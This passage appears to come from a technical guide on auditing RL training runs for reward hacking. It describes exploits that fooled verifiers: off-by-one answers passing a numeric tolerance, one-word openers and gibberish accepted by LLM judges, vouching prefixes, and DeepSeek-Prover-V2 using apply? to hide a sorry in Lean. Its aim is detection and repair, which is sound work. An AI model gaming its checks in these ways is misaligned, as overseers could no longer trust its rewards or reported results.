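where $\hat f_g$ is the estimated density. Reviewers start where this difference is largest and then move to other distinctive regions. Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would inspect, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case.

| Coding benchmark | Full method | Spreading readings out, ignoring density | Random reading |
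|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 149 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 40 | 29 |

Choosing actions to read only because they were far from those already read did worse on average than random reading in all three cases, although the paper's text gives the number as two. Odd outputs are common, so oddness alone is weak evidence. The useful signal was a behavior that was common in one group and rare in the others. In a mathematics run, auditors could compare high-reward rollouts from early and late in training, using summaries that leave out the subject of the problem. Guessing a general rule from three examples would then look similar in algebra and geometry.

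Nobody appears to have tested this on a mathematics run, and Zhong and colleagues warn that a very rare behavior may not form a visible cluster. A comparison over time also fails if the policy used the trick from the start, as Zhang's coding models did when they wrote wrong but passing programs. Comparing the policy's rollouts with a different model's might help in that case, if the other model doesn't use the same trick.

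Readers may also overrate the patterns they find. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model trained to play the board game Diplomacy. The game environment's developers rated the helpfulness of descriptions of how the model changed during training, and gave the highest average ratings to those drawn from language-model summaries. But only 3 of those 14 descriptions significantly helped another model tell early training outputs from late ones. Testing a suspected pattern on fresh rollouts is safer than relying on how interesting it looks.

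### The off-by-one answer

The answer 10,001 in the worked example shows the method's main blind spot. The program in Xin's September 2026 study that accepts such answers compares them with the reference in three stages: first as strings, then as numbers and finally as symbolic expressions. The tolerance belongs to the numerical stage, which accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $b$ when

$$\frac{|a-b|}{|b|} \le 10^{-4}$$

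If the answer is off by one, the left side is $1/|b|$, which falls to the limit when the reference $b$ reaches 10,000. Xin tested 1,287 off-by-one answers and found a step at exactly that value.

| Size of the reference answer | Answers tested | Accepted by the three-stage program | Accepted by the other three verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 to 99 | 134 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 to 999 | 560 | 0% | 0% |
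| 1,000 to 9,999 | 367 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 131 | 100% | 0% |
| 100,000 and above | 75 | 100% | 0% |

The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% only reflects how many large numbers were in the test. On any given problem, the program either always makes this mistake or never does. The accepted range also widens as the reference answer grows, so when that answer is one million, a policy that only estimates will pass with any integer within 100 of it.

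A tighter tolerance raises the threshold but does not remove it. An example in NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to building verifiers, uses one part in a million, which by the same arithmetic would accept off-by-one answers once the correct answer reaches about one million. The guide recommends choosing the tolerance for each task and testing that the verifier rejects a near miss. The near miss has to be a large number, because even the faulty program rejects 13 when the answer is 12.

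The answer 10,001 has the same template as 10,000, so no reasonable novelty rule would flag it. Separate templates for five-digit integers would not help, because correct answers have five digits too. Templates that kept every digit would make such a large share of answers new that the list would be useless. The text of the rollout may not help either, since a solution that miscounts one endpoint can otherwise read like a correct one. If the policy has switched to estimating, a phrase count might pick up more uses of "approximately", but the policy can estimate without using that word.

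A direct check is much better here. A program can list every rewarded rollout in which the extracted answer and the reference answer are different integers, without anyone having to judge what is unusual. The check depends on the reference answer being right, so it can't find a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference.

Moya and colleagues prove a limit on monitors of the training record that also applies to novelty rules. Even if a team knows that some rewarded answers are wrong, a novelty rule can't guarantee the right label for any particular one. Refining the templates can't remove this limit, but it can help detect exploits that happen to leave evidence in the record.

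Ordinary answers can also come from unsound reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used an automatic judge to find correct benchmark answers that models had reached by guessing, searching or generalizing from a few cases. These made up 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct, depending on the model. The judge found only 61% of the cases that experts had identified, so the true shares may be higher.

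Ren and colleagues use a strict definition, however. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, and it tested primes near its sixth root until the product matched. They classify this as a shortcut, but prime factorization is unique, so the matching product proves the answer and an audit should label the solution correct.

### Dividing 300 readings

The three faults in the worked example also show how the three ways of sampling differ.

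| Exploit | Random paid rollouts | Pass-rate jumps | New answer forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone symbol | Obvious once the sample includes one | Visible if the policy uses it on nearly every attempt at a problem it used to fail | Visible almost as soon as it earns a reward |
| Near-miss integer | Visible if the reader compares the digits with the reference | Visible if estimating turns failures into passes, and the flagged problems will share large answers | Invisible |
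| Several answers in one box | Visible if the reader checks what the problem asked for | Mostly invisible where the policy was already guessing right half the time | Visible, especially where the reference is a single number |

Random selection gives a rollout the same chance of being read whichever of the three exploits it contains. The simple jump rule would miss most of the double answers because it requires a low pass rate on the first visit to a problem, which is rare when the policy already passes that problem half the time.

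An audit of 300 rollouts could reasonably include 150 chosen at random, 90 from problems whose pass rate jumped, and 60 with answers in forms that are new or becoming more common. The 90 would cover 45 problems, with one rollout from before the jump and one from after it for each problem. The 60 would cover 20 templates, with three rollouts each. This split is based on reasoning rather than measurement, since no published experiment appears to have compared the three methods on the same mathematics run.

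Random reading gets the largest share because it can find exploits that look ordinary and cause no jump. If it is cut from 300 rollouts to 150, an exploit must make up 2% of rewarded rollouts, rather than 1%, to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. New forms get the smallest share because a few readings usually show whether a form is harmless. The integer comparison should run first because it requires reading only when it finds a mismatch.

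A team with a model-based verifier should move some of its readings from random rollouts to answers whose form is new, because such a verifier may accept text that contains no mathematics. If the run uses each problem only once, the team should spend the 90 readings for jumps on random rollouts instead. However the readings are divided, auditors should estimate the base rate from the random ones alone, because including rollouts picked as suspicious will inflate the estimate.

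## From a suspicious rollout to a confirmed exploit

To confirm that a false positive is part of an exploit, reviewers have to show that the same trick pays on other problems and that training has made it more common. They can do this in six steps, most of which need only the verifier and the logs:

1. Rerun the verifier about ten times on the stored text, using the version that set the reward. This separates a lucky verdict from a stable one.
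2. Cut the text down to the smallest part that still earns the reward.
3. Attach that part to unrelated problems and count how often it pays.
4. Search the logs for it, among rejected rollouts as well as rewarded ones.
5. Find the first training step at which it earned a reward.
6. Estimate its share of the rewarded rollouts at different points in the run.

To find the text that triggers the reward, the reviewer deletes half of the rollout, reruns the verifier, keeps whichever half still earns the reward, and repeats. Finding a single trigger sentence among 64 takes six rounds. If neither half earns the reward alone, the reviewer removes smaller pieces one at a time.

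A suspected exploit can't always be copied to other problems as a fixed string. When a policy earns a reward by boxing "4, 9" for a problem whose answer is 9, the exploit is to put a wrong value beside the right one, so the reviewer has to build such a pair for each of the other problems. To test for a tolerance fault, the reviewer gives each problem an answer that is slightly off. Testing on other problems also screens out rewards caused by a wrong reference answer. If the training set stores 10,002 for one problem by mistake, that number earns a reward there and almost nowhere else.

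The third step needs ordinary wrong answers as a control, because some model-based verifiers accept a fair share of all wrong answers. If the trick earns reward on 60 of 100 problems and an ordinary wrong answer earns it on 2, the trick is responsible for most of the difference.

Log searches also pick up innocent text, so someone has to read a sample of the matches. Suppose a search matches 4,000 of 200,000 rewarded rollouts, and 45 of 50 randomly chosen matches are exploits. The estimate is then 3,600 exploits, or 1.8% of rewarded rollouts, with a 95% interval of about 3,100 to 3,900. Variants that the search misses would add to this. If the share was already 1.8% in the first few steps, training hasn't taught the policy to use the exploit more often, but the verifier still needs repair.

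### The run that answered "Thought Process:"

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, compared each response with a reference answer. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained on 30,000 items from WebInstructSub, a general collection of web questions, so this was not strictly a mathematics run.

Early in training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short, while the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, surged. These changes prompted Zhao and colleagues to read the policy's responses. The policy was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge was rewarding them.

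After the run, the policy answered "Thought Process:" to 94.26% of 5,000 new questions, and the judge marked about 90% of all its responses correct. Thirteen openers made up 99.2% of the output. "Solution", the paper's best-known example, is not among them, so the policy could rarely have used it by then.

These outputs were too short to cut further. For the third step, Zhao and colleagues chose ten strings: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the whole response to every question in five test sets, three of them mathematical: GSM8K, MATH and problems from the AIME, an American competition. None of the strings answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive and nobody has to label the results. The table gives the share of MATH problems on which each judge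 accepted the string.

| Judge | Blank space | Colon | "Thought process:" | "Solution" | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (the run's judge) | 70.0% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 88.6% | 78.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.4% | 91.7% | 88.7% | 88.5% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 31.0% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 10.0% | 22.3% | 35.9% | 17.5% |
| GPT-o1 | 8.5% | 6.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% | 6.3% |
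| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7% | 53.6% | 23.8% | 32.2% | 25.6% |
| General-Verifier | 66.8% | 8.3% | 55.2% | 0.6% | 13.8% |

The last row shows that testing only the string a reviewer found can miss others that the verifier accepts. General-Verifier, a small model trained to check answers, almost never accepts "Solution" but accepts a blank space two times in three. The rates also depend on the questions. GPT-4o's average over the ten strings was 21.5% on GSM8K and 3.6% on the AIME problems.

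Small changes of wording matter for the log search too, because a search for the exact words of the first case would miss variants that also work. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones with embeddings close to the known openers. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let's do this step by step.", as a correct answer on 50% of GSM8K problems.

### A brace and a string of gibberish

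Huang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on mathematics with a hybrid verifier, whose model-based half was a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained themselves. At around iteration 450, the reward surged and diverged from GPT-4o's grades, which later fell steeply. The team then read the outputs and found that most of the exploits were either a single character, such as an opening brace, or long runs of meaningless text.

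The team also published what the verifier wrote before two of these verdicts, which explains more than the rollouts do. One problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, and the reference answer was 0.3. The policy answered with a brace. The verifier filled in the missing content from the reference answer, treating the brace as a set containing 0.3, and declared that set equivalent to 0.3. In the other example, the policy's answer was gibberish and the reference answer was 2,039,191. The verifier copied out the gibberish and declared the two equivalent without any argument. When a model sets the reward, the reviewer's record should include that model's output.

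This verifier also shows why the first step requires several reruns. In its static tests, the team sampled the verifier's output with some randomness, so getting the same verdict a second time would prove little.

The exploit also appeared on other training sets. With the same verifier on a second mathematics dataset, reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades at step 400, and the best model averaged 55.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 58.7% with rule-based verification alone. On a general science dataset, reward and grades diverged after about 200 steps.

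Huang and colleagues then wrote 13 types of bad answer and tried each on 471 training problems. Two types came from the run. The others included prefixes asserting that the answer is correct ("As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct"), claims to have checked it, and instructions to the verifier. The table gives the share of these answers that each verifier accepted.

| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Vouching prefixes | Claims of checking | Average of all 13 |
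|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's verifier before its training | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| The same model after training | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 30.2% | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

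Training made the verifier more likely to accept most of these answers but halved its acceptance of gibberish, one of the two kinds of output the policy learned to produce. The test used random strings of 1,000 characters, whereas the policy could repeat whichever strings had already been rewarded. A modest acceptance rate on made-up examples is therefore weak evidence that the verifier will resist exploitation.

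In both 2025 cases, people first noticed a change in a curve and then found the cause by reading rollouts. Neither case shows people finding an exploit that wasn't visible in the curves. The published dates mark when the curves moved, but it is unknown when the exploits began, because neither team reports searching its training logs for the first rewarded use of the exploit.

### What later tests found about model judges

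Qwen2.5-72B accepts a colon on 86.6% of MATH problems in one table but empty symbols on 0.4% of problems in the other, probably mostly because the prompts differ. For untrained judges, Huang and colleagues describe a prompt that omits the question and includes an instruction to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, the same model's average acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. A team should therefore test its judge with the exact prompt that the run uses.

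Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution with the reference answer, ignoring the response. That would explain why removing the question helps, and why the rates within the Qwen2.5 family were lower at 7 and 14 billion parameters than at 32 and 72 billion. Removing the question can also cause errors, since a judge may need it to determine that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. It helped much less on NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions, where the rate fell from 62.3% to 50.1%.

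Asking the judge to reason first is an unreliable defense. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B's average on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, while Qwen2.5-72B's average on a multi-subject question set fell from 51.4% to 5.3%.

The most encouraging result came from xVerify, which was trained to give its verdict without reasoning first. In the full training run with xVerify-3B, reward stayed in line with GPT-4o's grades, and the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550. Huang and colleagues argue that a bad answer can influence the reasoning a judge writes before its verdict. That can't be the whole explanation, because the worst judges in the first table had to reply with only yes or no. Training on labeled verdicts may matter as much. Zhao and colleagues' Multi-sub RM, which was also trained that way, replies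 yes or no too, but it accepted the ten strings only 1.1% of the time across the five test sets.

### When the text gives nothing away

Cutting a rollout down works only if the trick appears in its text, but a policy can also take the answer from a hint in the prompt and write a plausible derivation around it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose a test for this called TRACE. They assume that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem, so a policy that exploits one should be able to get the reward before it finishes reasoning.

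The test cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the policy to answer at once, and records how often the run's own verifier pays. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each cut. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning kept:

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}[R(f)]\,df$$

Here $R(f)$ is the reward for an answer forced after a fraction $f$ of the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning is cut at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. An honest solution might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for an average of 0.32. A policy that copied the answer might earn 0.8 and then 1 at every later cut, for an average of 0.96. The threshold for suspicion is the average score of the policy before training.

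Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted two loopholes in mathematics training. One put each problem's answer in front of it, and the other made the verifier accept any negative number as well as the right answer. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with the first loophole solved 75.2% of problems when the true answer was in front, 19.6% when there was no number and 1.3% when the number was wrong. A policy trained without the loophole scored about 27% in all three conditions. Removing or changing a suspected hint is the most direct way available to confirm an exploit, because it tests whether the hint causes the policy's success.

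TRACE was compared with a monitor, Qwen2.5-72B, that checked the full reasoning for signs of cheating. F1 scores measure how well each method identified exploits among rewarded responses.

| Policy | Leaked answer: monitor | Leaked answer: TRACE | Negative numbers: monitor | Negative numbers: TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 0.755 | 0.964 | 0.830 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.660 | 0.932 | 0.528 | 0.927 |
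| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.898 | 0.558 | 0.878 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.517 | 0.883 | 0.394 | 0.875 |

The monitor did worse as the policies got larger, while TRACE declined much less. TRACE was weaker on programming tasks, scoring 0.59 to 0.65, but the monitor scored below 0.5 on them.

A person might do better than the monitor on some of these rollouts. In one published example, the policy counts arrangements of books, gets 115,200 and answers −115,200. Anyone who looks at the final answer will see that it is wrong, because a count can't be negative. In another, the policy reaches the leaked answer by giving 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 as 48, when it is 96. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic would label that unsound reasoning, although they might not guess where the 48 came from. The truncation test is better than any reader at detecting a leaked answer with a sound derivation attached, because the text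 contains no visible error.

The team also tried to find a loophole without knowing what it was. They trained a policy on data in which about a quarter of the problems included the leaked answer, sorted its responses into two clusters by TRACE score, and asked a language model how the clusters differed. The model's response identified the numbers at the start of the problems. In the published excerpt, the numbers are described as a sign that the problems came from a textbook, so a person may still have had to notice that each number was the answer to its problem.

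A high score can also have innocent causes. The policy may be able to answer an easy problem without writing out any reasoning, or it may guess correctly on a multiple-choice question. If the starting policy already uses the loophole, the threshold will be too high. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also expect that penalizing high scores during training would teach the policy to keep the shortcut out of its reasoning until the end, so the test is better kept for audits. They tested only planted loopholes.

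### Restating the problem

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) uses a different test, on tasks where a model must find a logical rule behind labeled examples. A good answer might be that trains carrying red cars go east. Some models instead list each train's direction. The ordinary verifier accepts the list because it checks only whether the answer labels the given examples correctly.

Isomorphic Perturbation Testing checks an output a second time, against a logically identical version of the task. Suppose the second version renames every train but leaves its cars unchanged. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names no longer labels any train. An output that passes the first check but fails the second is a shortcut, and the test identifies it without anyone having to read it.

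*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* reports such shortcuts in models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, but none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which were not trained this way. The shortcuts became more common on harder tasks and when models had more computation available for each answer. The two groups of models differ in many other ways, so the controlled training runs are better evidence about the cause. In those runs, training against the ordinary verifier produced the shortcuts, while training against the restated tasks eliminated them.

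Mathematics problems with short answers need a different version of the test, in which the policy solves the restated problem from scratch, because a number can't be checked against a renamed problem. For example, a problem that asks how many whole numbers lie strictly between 0 and 10,001 could be changed to ask how many lie strictly between 5 and 10,006, which has the same answer. If the policy solves the first version nearly every time and the second hardly ever, it has probably memorized the answer or picked up a cue in the wording. If the fault is in how answers are compared, the exploit still works after the restatement, because an estimate of 10,001 is within the tolerance both times.

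### Repairing the verifier and rescoring the logs

Once reviewers have confirmed an exploit, their labels can help repair the verifier. A rule-based verifier may need only a one-line change, such as exact comparison for integers. To repair a model-based verifier, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 generated solutions, which usually only introduces the work, and labeled it as incorrect. They added these to 160,000 existing examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the combined set. The added examples included none of the ten test strings, yet the new judge accepted those strings only 0.1% of the time on average. Its agreement with human labels on ordinary responses was still high (kappa 0.90).

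The improvement from the 20,000 added examples is smaller than it looks. Multi-sub RM, trained only on the original 160,000, already accepted each string at most 0.3% of the time on the three mathematics sets. The additions mainly helped on general questions, where the worst acceptance rate was 11.5% for Multi-sub RM and 2.9% for the new judge.

Before training resumes, a repaired verifier should reject the confirmed exploit and its variants, still accept a set of correct answers in awkward notation, and reject a fresh batch of generated bad answers. Ray proposes testing with generated bad answers before any training starts, and the same test works equally well after a repair. Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that the verifier is safe, since the one exploited with a brace had also done better than its predecessor in static tests.

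The team can then run the new verifier over the stored rollouts. This gives a corrected reward curve and shows how the exploit's share grew, which helps the team choose an earlier checkpoint to resume from. Reviewers can also check the rollouts whose verdicts changed, which will include some correct answers that the new verifier wrongly rejects. Rescoring can't show what the policy would have learned from the right rewards, because the policy would have written different rollouts if it had been trained on them.

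### Correcting the policy from audited examples

Sometimes people can recognize an exploit that nobody can write a rule for. Moya and colleagues propose leaving the verifier as it is and using audit labels to correct the policy's updates. They prove that such labels are necessary, because no method that uses only the training record can guarantee that rewarded errors become rarer without correct answers also becoming rarer.

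Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy writes a correct rollout and $p_H$ the probability that it writes a rewarded wrong one. If the verifier never rejects correct work, the expected reward is $p = p_G + p_H$. Ordinary training moves the parameters along $g$, the gradient of $p$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the wrong rollouts that auditors have identified. The obvious correction, moving the parameters against the gradient of $p_A$, can make correct rollouts less likely as well as wrong ones, because both depend on the same parameters. This happened early in one of the team's small simulations.

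Their method, projected audit correction, removes the part of that push that would change the total reward:

$$u = -\lambda\left(I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_A$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Since $u$ is perpendicular to $g$, it doesn't change how fast $p$ is growing at that moment, so any reduction it causes in $p_H$ must be matched by an equal increase in $p_G$. The guarantee assumes continuous training, a correction strong enough to overcome the effect of the reward, and audits that cover every exploit the policy uses. Partial coverage can be enough if the audited errors point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

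In the deliberately simple language-model test, a model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audit covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when it covered a random quarter of them.

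In that task a program can check all the digits, so audits require no human reading. In a run that rewards 1,000 rollouts per step, reading a quarter of them would mean 250 judgments at every step. A team could instead label rollouts by searching for the confirmed exploit, but some labels would be wrong, and Moya and colleagues warn that wrong labels can weaken the correction. If the search is precise enough to supply the labels, the team could usually add it directly to the verifier instead.

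## When readers took an exploit for a skill: DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The steps for confirming an exploit only help a reader who already suspects one. In April 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes formal proofs. DeepSeek's researchers read some of the model's most unusual outputs and came across an exploit, but their report described it as a skill. An outside user questioned it within a day, and the public argument that followed shows how each side read the same proofs.

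### Lean, sorry and apply?

Lean's front end runs the tactics in a proof's text and assembles a complete formal proof, which it passes to the kernel for checking.

The tactic `sorry` is a placeholder for a proof to be filled in later, and Lean normally prints a warning that the theorem uses it. The tactic `apply?` searches Lean's library for a result that proves the current goal. If no result completes the proof, it lists partial suggestions and leaves a `sorry` in the gap. That is convenient for someone writing a proof interactively, but a finished proof shouldn't depend on it.

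### Thirteen extra problems

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Each could write a proof directly or reason in words first. PutnamBench contains 658 formalized problems from the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate competition. The large model solved 49 of them when it reasoned first. The small model, writing proofs directly, solved 13 that the large one had not, for a combined total of 62.

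The team looked more closely at the small model's outputs and noticed that they often used `Cardinal.toNat`, while the large model's outputs didn't. This function converts a cardinal number, which measures the size of a possibly infinite set, into an ordinary whole number. In its report, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", the team suggested that the technique helped the small model with problems that need delicate handling of cardinals.

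The report's own scores, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, gave some reason for doubt. They include results on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems.

| Model and mode | PutnamBench problems solved | ProofNet test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct | 23 | 24.7% |
| 7B, with reasoning | 11 | 29.6% |
| 671B, direct | 16 | 31.2% |
| 671B, with reasoning | 49 | 37.1% |

The small model came last on ProofNet when it wrote proofs without reasoning first. But on the harder Putnam problems, it solved more than twice as many this way as it did with reasoning, and it also beat the large model in the same mode. This reversal doesn't prove that the small model used an exploit, since a real skill could help on one benchmark and not on another, but it was a good reason to read the 13 proofs skeptically.

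### What the printed proofs contained

The report's appendix printed two of the small model's proofs. The theorem in one of them concerns an $n \times n$ matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. If the matrix contains an $a \times b$ block of 1s, the task is to show that $ab \le n$. Apart from some bookkeeping, the model's whole argument was

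$$ab = \text{toNat}(ab) \le \text{toNat}(n) = n$$

The two equalities only convert numbers to cardinals and back. The inequality between them is the theorem in different notation, and the model wrote `apply?` in place of a proof.

On May 1, Wang Jingting raised the problem in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion among Lean users that Jiang (2025) had opened. Wang had tried the 7B model and liked it, but pointed out that both printed proofs used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing substantial. About an hour and a half later, Jason Rute added that the proof ignored most of its assumptions.

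A reader who has never heard of `apply?` can still reject the matrix proof based on Rute's observation. Without the orthogonality assumption, the theorem is false. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix of 1s is itself a block of 1s, so $ab$ is 4 while $n$ is 2. An argument that never uses orthogonality would also apply to this matrix, so it must have a gap.

The other printed proof was meant to count certain pairs of polynomials, but it restated the required count several times without deriving it. Other users had trouble getting it to run, possibly because the typesetting had damaged its indentation.

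DeepSeek had also released 439 proofs for miniF2F, a benchmark based mostly on high-school competition problems. That afternoon Auguste Poiroux reran them in the same version of Lean and reported no problems. Five minutes later, Pietro Monticone pointed to one that contained `apply?`. Poiroux initially thought it was fine because he had misread `apply?` as `exact?`, another search command. His rerun had missed the false proof because it relied on the same Lean messages that DeepSeek's checker probably did. A plain text search found the command in that file and in no other file in the release.

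InfoQ (2025) soon reported the doubts, quoting Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, who relayed the suspicion that the Putnam proofs were nonsense with a hidden `sorry`.

### How the fault hid the gap

It took the Lean users about a day to work out what had happened. Thomas Zhu first argued that the odd use of cardinals had nothing to do with the false proofs. After reproducing the fault in a few lines, he took back much of what he had said. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, gives the short example, and Jiang's thread supplies the rest of the explanation:

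1. The proof calls `apply?` on a goal that the search can't prove, so `apply?` fills the gap with a `sorry`.
2. In Lean 4.12.0 and earlier, this was a "synthetic" `sorry`, a kind that Lean normally inserts where it has already reported an error. Lean then holds back later messages, to avoid burying the user in consequences of the same mistake. But `apply?` had not reported any error.
3. `Cardinal.toNat` brings in a universe level that the theorem's statement doesn't mention. Lean sorts types into a hierarchy of universes, and a stray level of this kind should cause an error.
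4. Lean holds back that error too. It doesn't add the theorem to its environment, the record of established results, so the kernel never checks the proof.
5. The output contains no error and no warning about `sorry`. A checker that only reads the output marks the proof as correct.

Zhu's example uses these ingredients to "prove" `False`, which has no proof, in two commands. With `apply?` alone, Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, still printed its warning about `sorry`. The stray universe level made the warning disappear, so the technique Ren, Shao and colleagues had taken for a skill was half of the exploit.

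No false proof ever reached the kernel, so it never accepted one. Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous version of the prover and co-wrote the 2025 report, said that the earlier checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should work the same way.

### Which checks would have caught it

In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (May 5, 2025), Rute counted at least three false proofs: the two printed Putnam proofs and the one for miniF2F. He also listed which common checks would have exposed them. The table combines his list with tests that other users ran in Lean 4.9.0.

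| Check | Catches the exploit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Lean's messages | No | The fault hides both the error and the warning |
| Compiling the file with `lake build` | No | Compilation finishes without an error |
| lean4checker alone, which replays compiled theorems through the kernel | No | The compiled file doesn't contain the theorem, so there is nothing to replay |
| `#print axioms`, which lists the unproved assumptions behind a theorem | Yes | Lean replies that the theorem doesn't exist |
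| Autograder or SafeVerify, which compare the submission with a reference statement | Yes | The required theorem is missing |

`#print axioms` caught the false proofs partly by luck. It was supposed to show that a theorem depends on `sorry`, but it failed before it could do so. A script that searched the output only for the name of the `sorry` axiom would have passed these proofs. The script has to confirm that the theorem exists and depends on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

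Zhu also found a separate fault in Lean 4.19.0, where `#print axioms` could list no axioms for a theorem containing `sorry`. Compiling the theorem still produced an error, so a team that checked both compile errors and axioms would have caught the problem. DeepSeek's model can't have exploited this fault, because it trained and ran on an older version of Lean.

SafeVerify, written by a forum user called GasStationManager, requires a proof to contain the right theorem, with the right statement and only standard axioms. GasStationManager adapted it to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it overnight on the miniF2F proofs. It rejected the one proof known to be false and passed the other 438, though one of those needed a computer with more memory. GasStationManager recommended that labs build the safest available check into training, even though it slows the run, because repairing a model afterward wastes the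 computing time already spent.

Upgrading Lean would also have fixed this fault, but a team that upgraded in the middle of a run would start rejecting many correct proofs until the policy learned the new names of library results. When another user tried the released proofs in version 4.19.0, 73 of them (about 17%) failed, mostly because library results had been renamed.

### The corrected scores

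George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, obtained the 49 proofs behind the large model's score and ran SafeVerify on them, and all 49 passed. He then read them alongside the original problems and found that two of the formal statements contained mistakes that made them much easier to prove than intended. SafeVerify could not have caught these mistakes because each proof did establish the formal statement it came with. After DeepSeek received the corrected statements, the score was 47 out of 657. Tsoukalas announced it on June 3 and still called the model a step change for the field. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a competing prover, later used 47 as the record to beat.

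Tsoukalas checked the large model's proofs but not the small model's 13 extra ones. DeepSeek revised its report that summer. According to an August post in Jiang's thread, the revision acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. The post gives no exact number, so it is unclear how many of the 13 proofs were false beyond the two that were printed.

The revision also lowered the miniF2F validation score in one category from 18 out of 18 to 17, and DeepSeek removed the false proof from the download. The headline score of 88.9% came from the test half of miniF2F, and the proofs released for that half had passed SafeVerify.

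### What training contributed

The small 7B model's direct mode was trained in several stages, although the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" attributes the technique to one. Much of the mode's data came from expert iteration. In each round, the current model attempts unsolved problems, Lean checks the attempts, and the successful ones become examples for fine-tuning the next model. DeepSeek fine-tuned the 7B model on proofs from this process and, as a form of distillation, on rollouts from the large model's reinforcement learning. It then trained the 7B model with reinforcement learning too.

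Ren, Shao and colleagues describe reinforcement learning mainly as a way to improve the mode that reasons first, but the 13 extra solutions came from the direct mode. The exploit could have spread through expert iteration, reinforcement learning or both. Expert iteration is just as vulnerable to a faulty checker, because it trains the model on every proof that passes. To catch an exploit at either stage, auditors would need to sample the accepted proofs before each round of fine-tuning as well as the reinforcement learning rollouts.

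The two Putnam proofs were benchmark outputs from a finished model, not a sample of training rollouts, so they can't show when the exploit began or how often it earned a reward. Xin recalled seeing no `apply?` in proofs from the previous version. This suggests the newer training introduced it, but Xin's recollection is weaker evidence than a search of the logs would be.

The false miniF2F proof may have come from the training process. GasStationManager inferred from the lowered score that the large model had written it, but the original report suggests another explanation. It says the validation results accumulated during curriculum learning, in which a 7B prover filled in the steps of proofs sketched by DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model. DeepSeek then ran the large model only on the remaining problems, and it solved two more, both in a different category from the one that later lost a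 point. If the released file is the proof collected during the curriculum, the pipeline counted it as a success and may have trained on it.

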